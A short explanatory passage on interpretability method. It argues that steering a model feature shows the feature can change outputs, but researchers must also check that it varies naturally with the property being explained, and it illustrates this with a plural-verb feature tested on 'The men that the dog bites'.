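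Editing a feature can show that it is able to change the model's output, but researchers also need to check that the feature normally varies with the property in the sentences they want to explain. For example, one feature strongly promoted plural verbs whenever researchers set it to a high value. But when they ran the model without editing the feature on phrases like "The men that the dog bites", it followed the grammatical number of "dog", not "men", so the model was not using it to make the next verb agree with "men".
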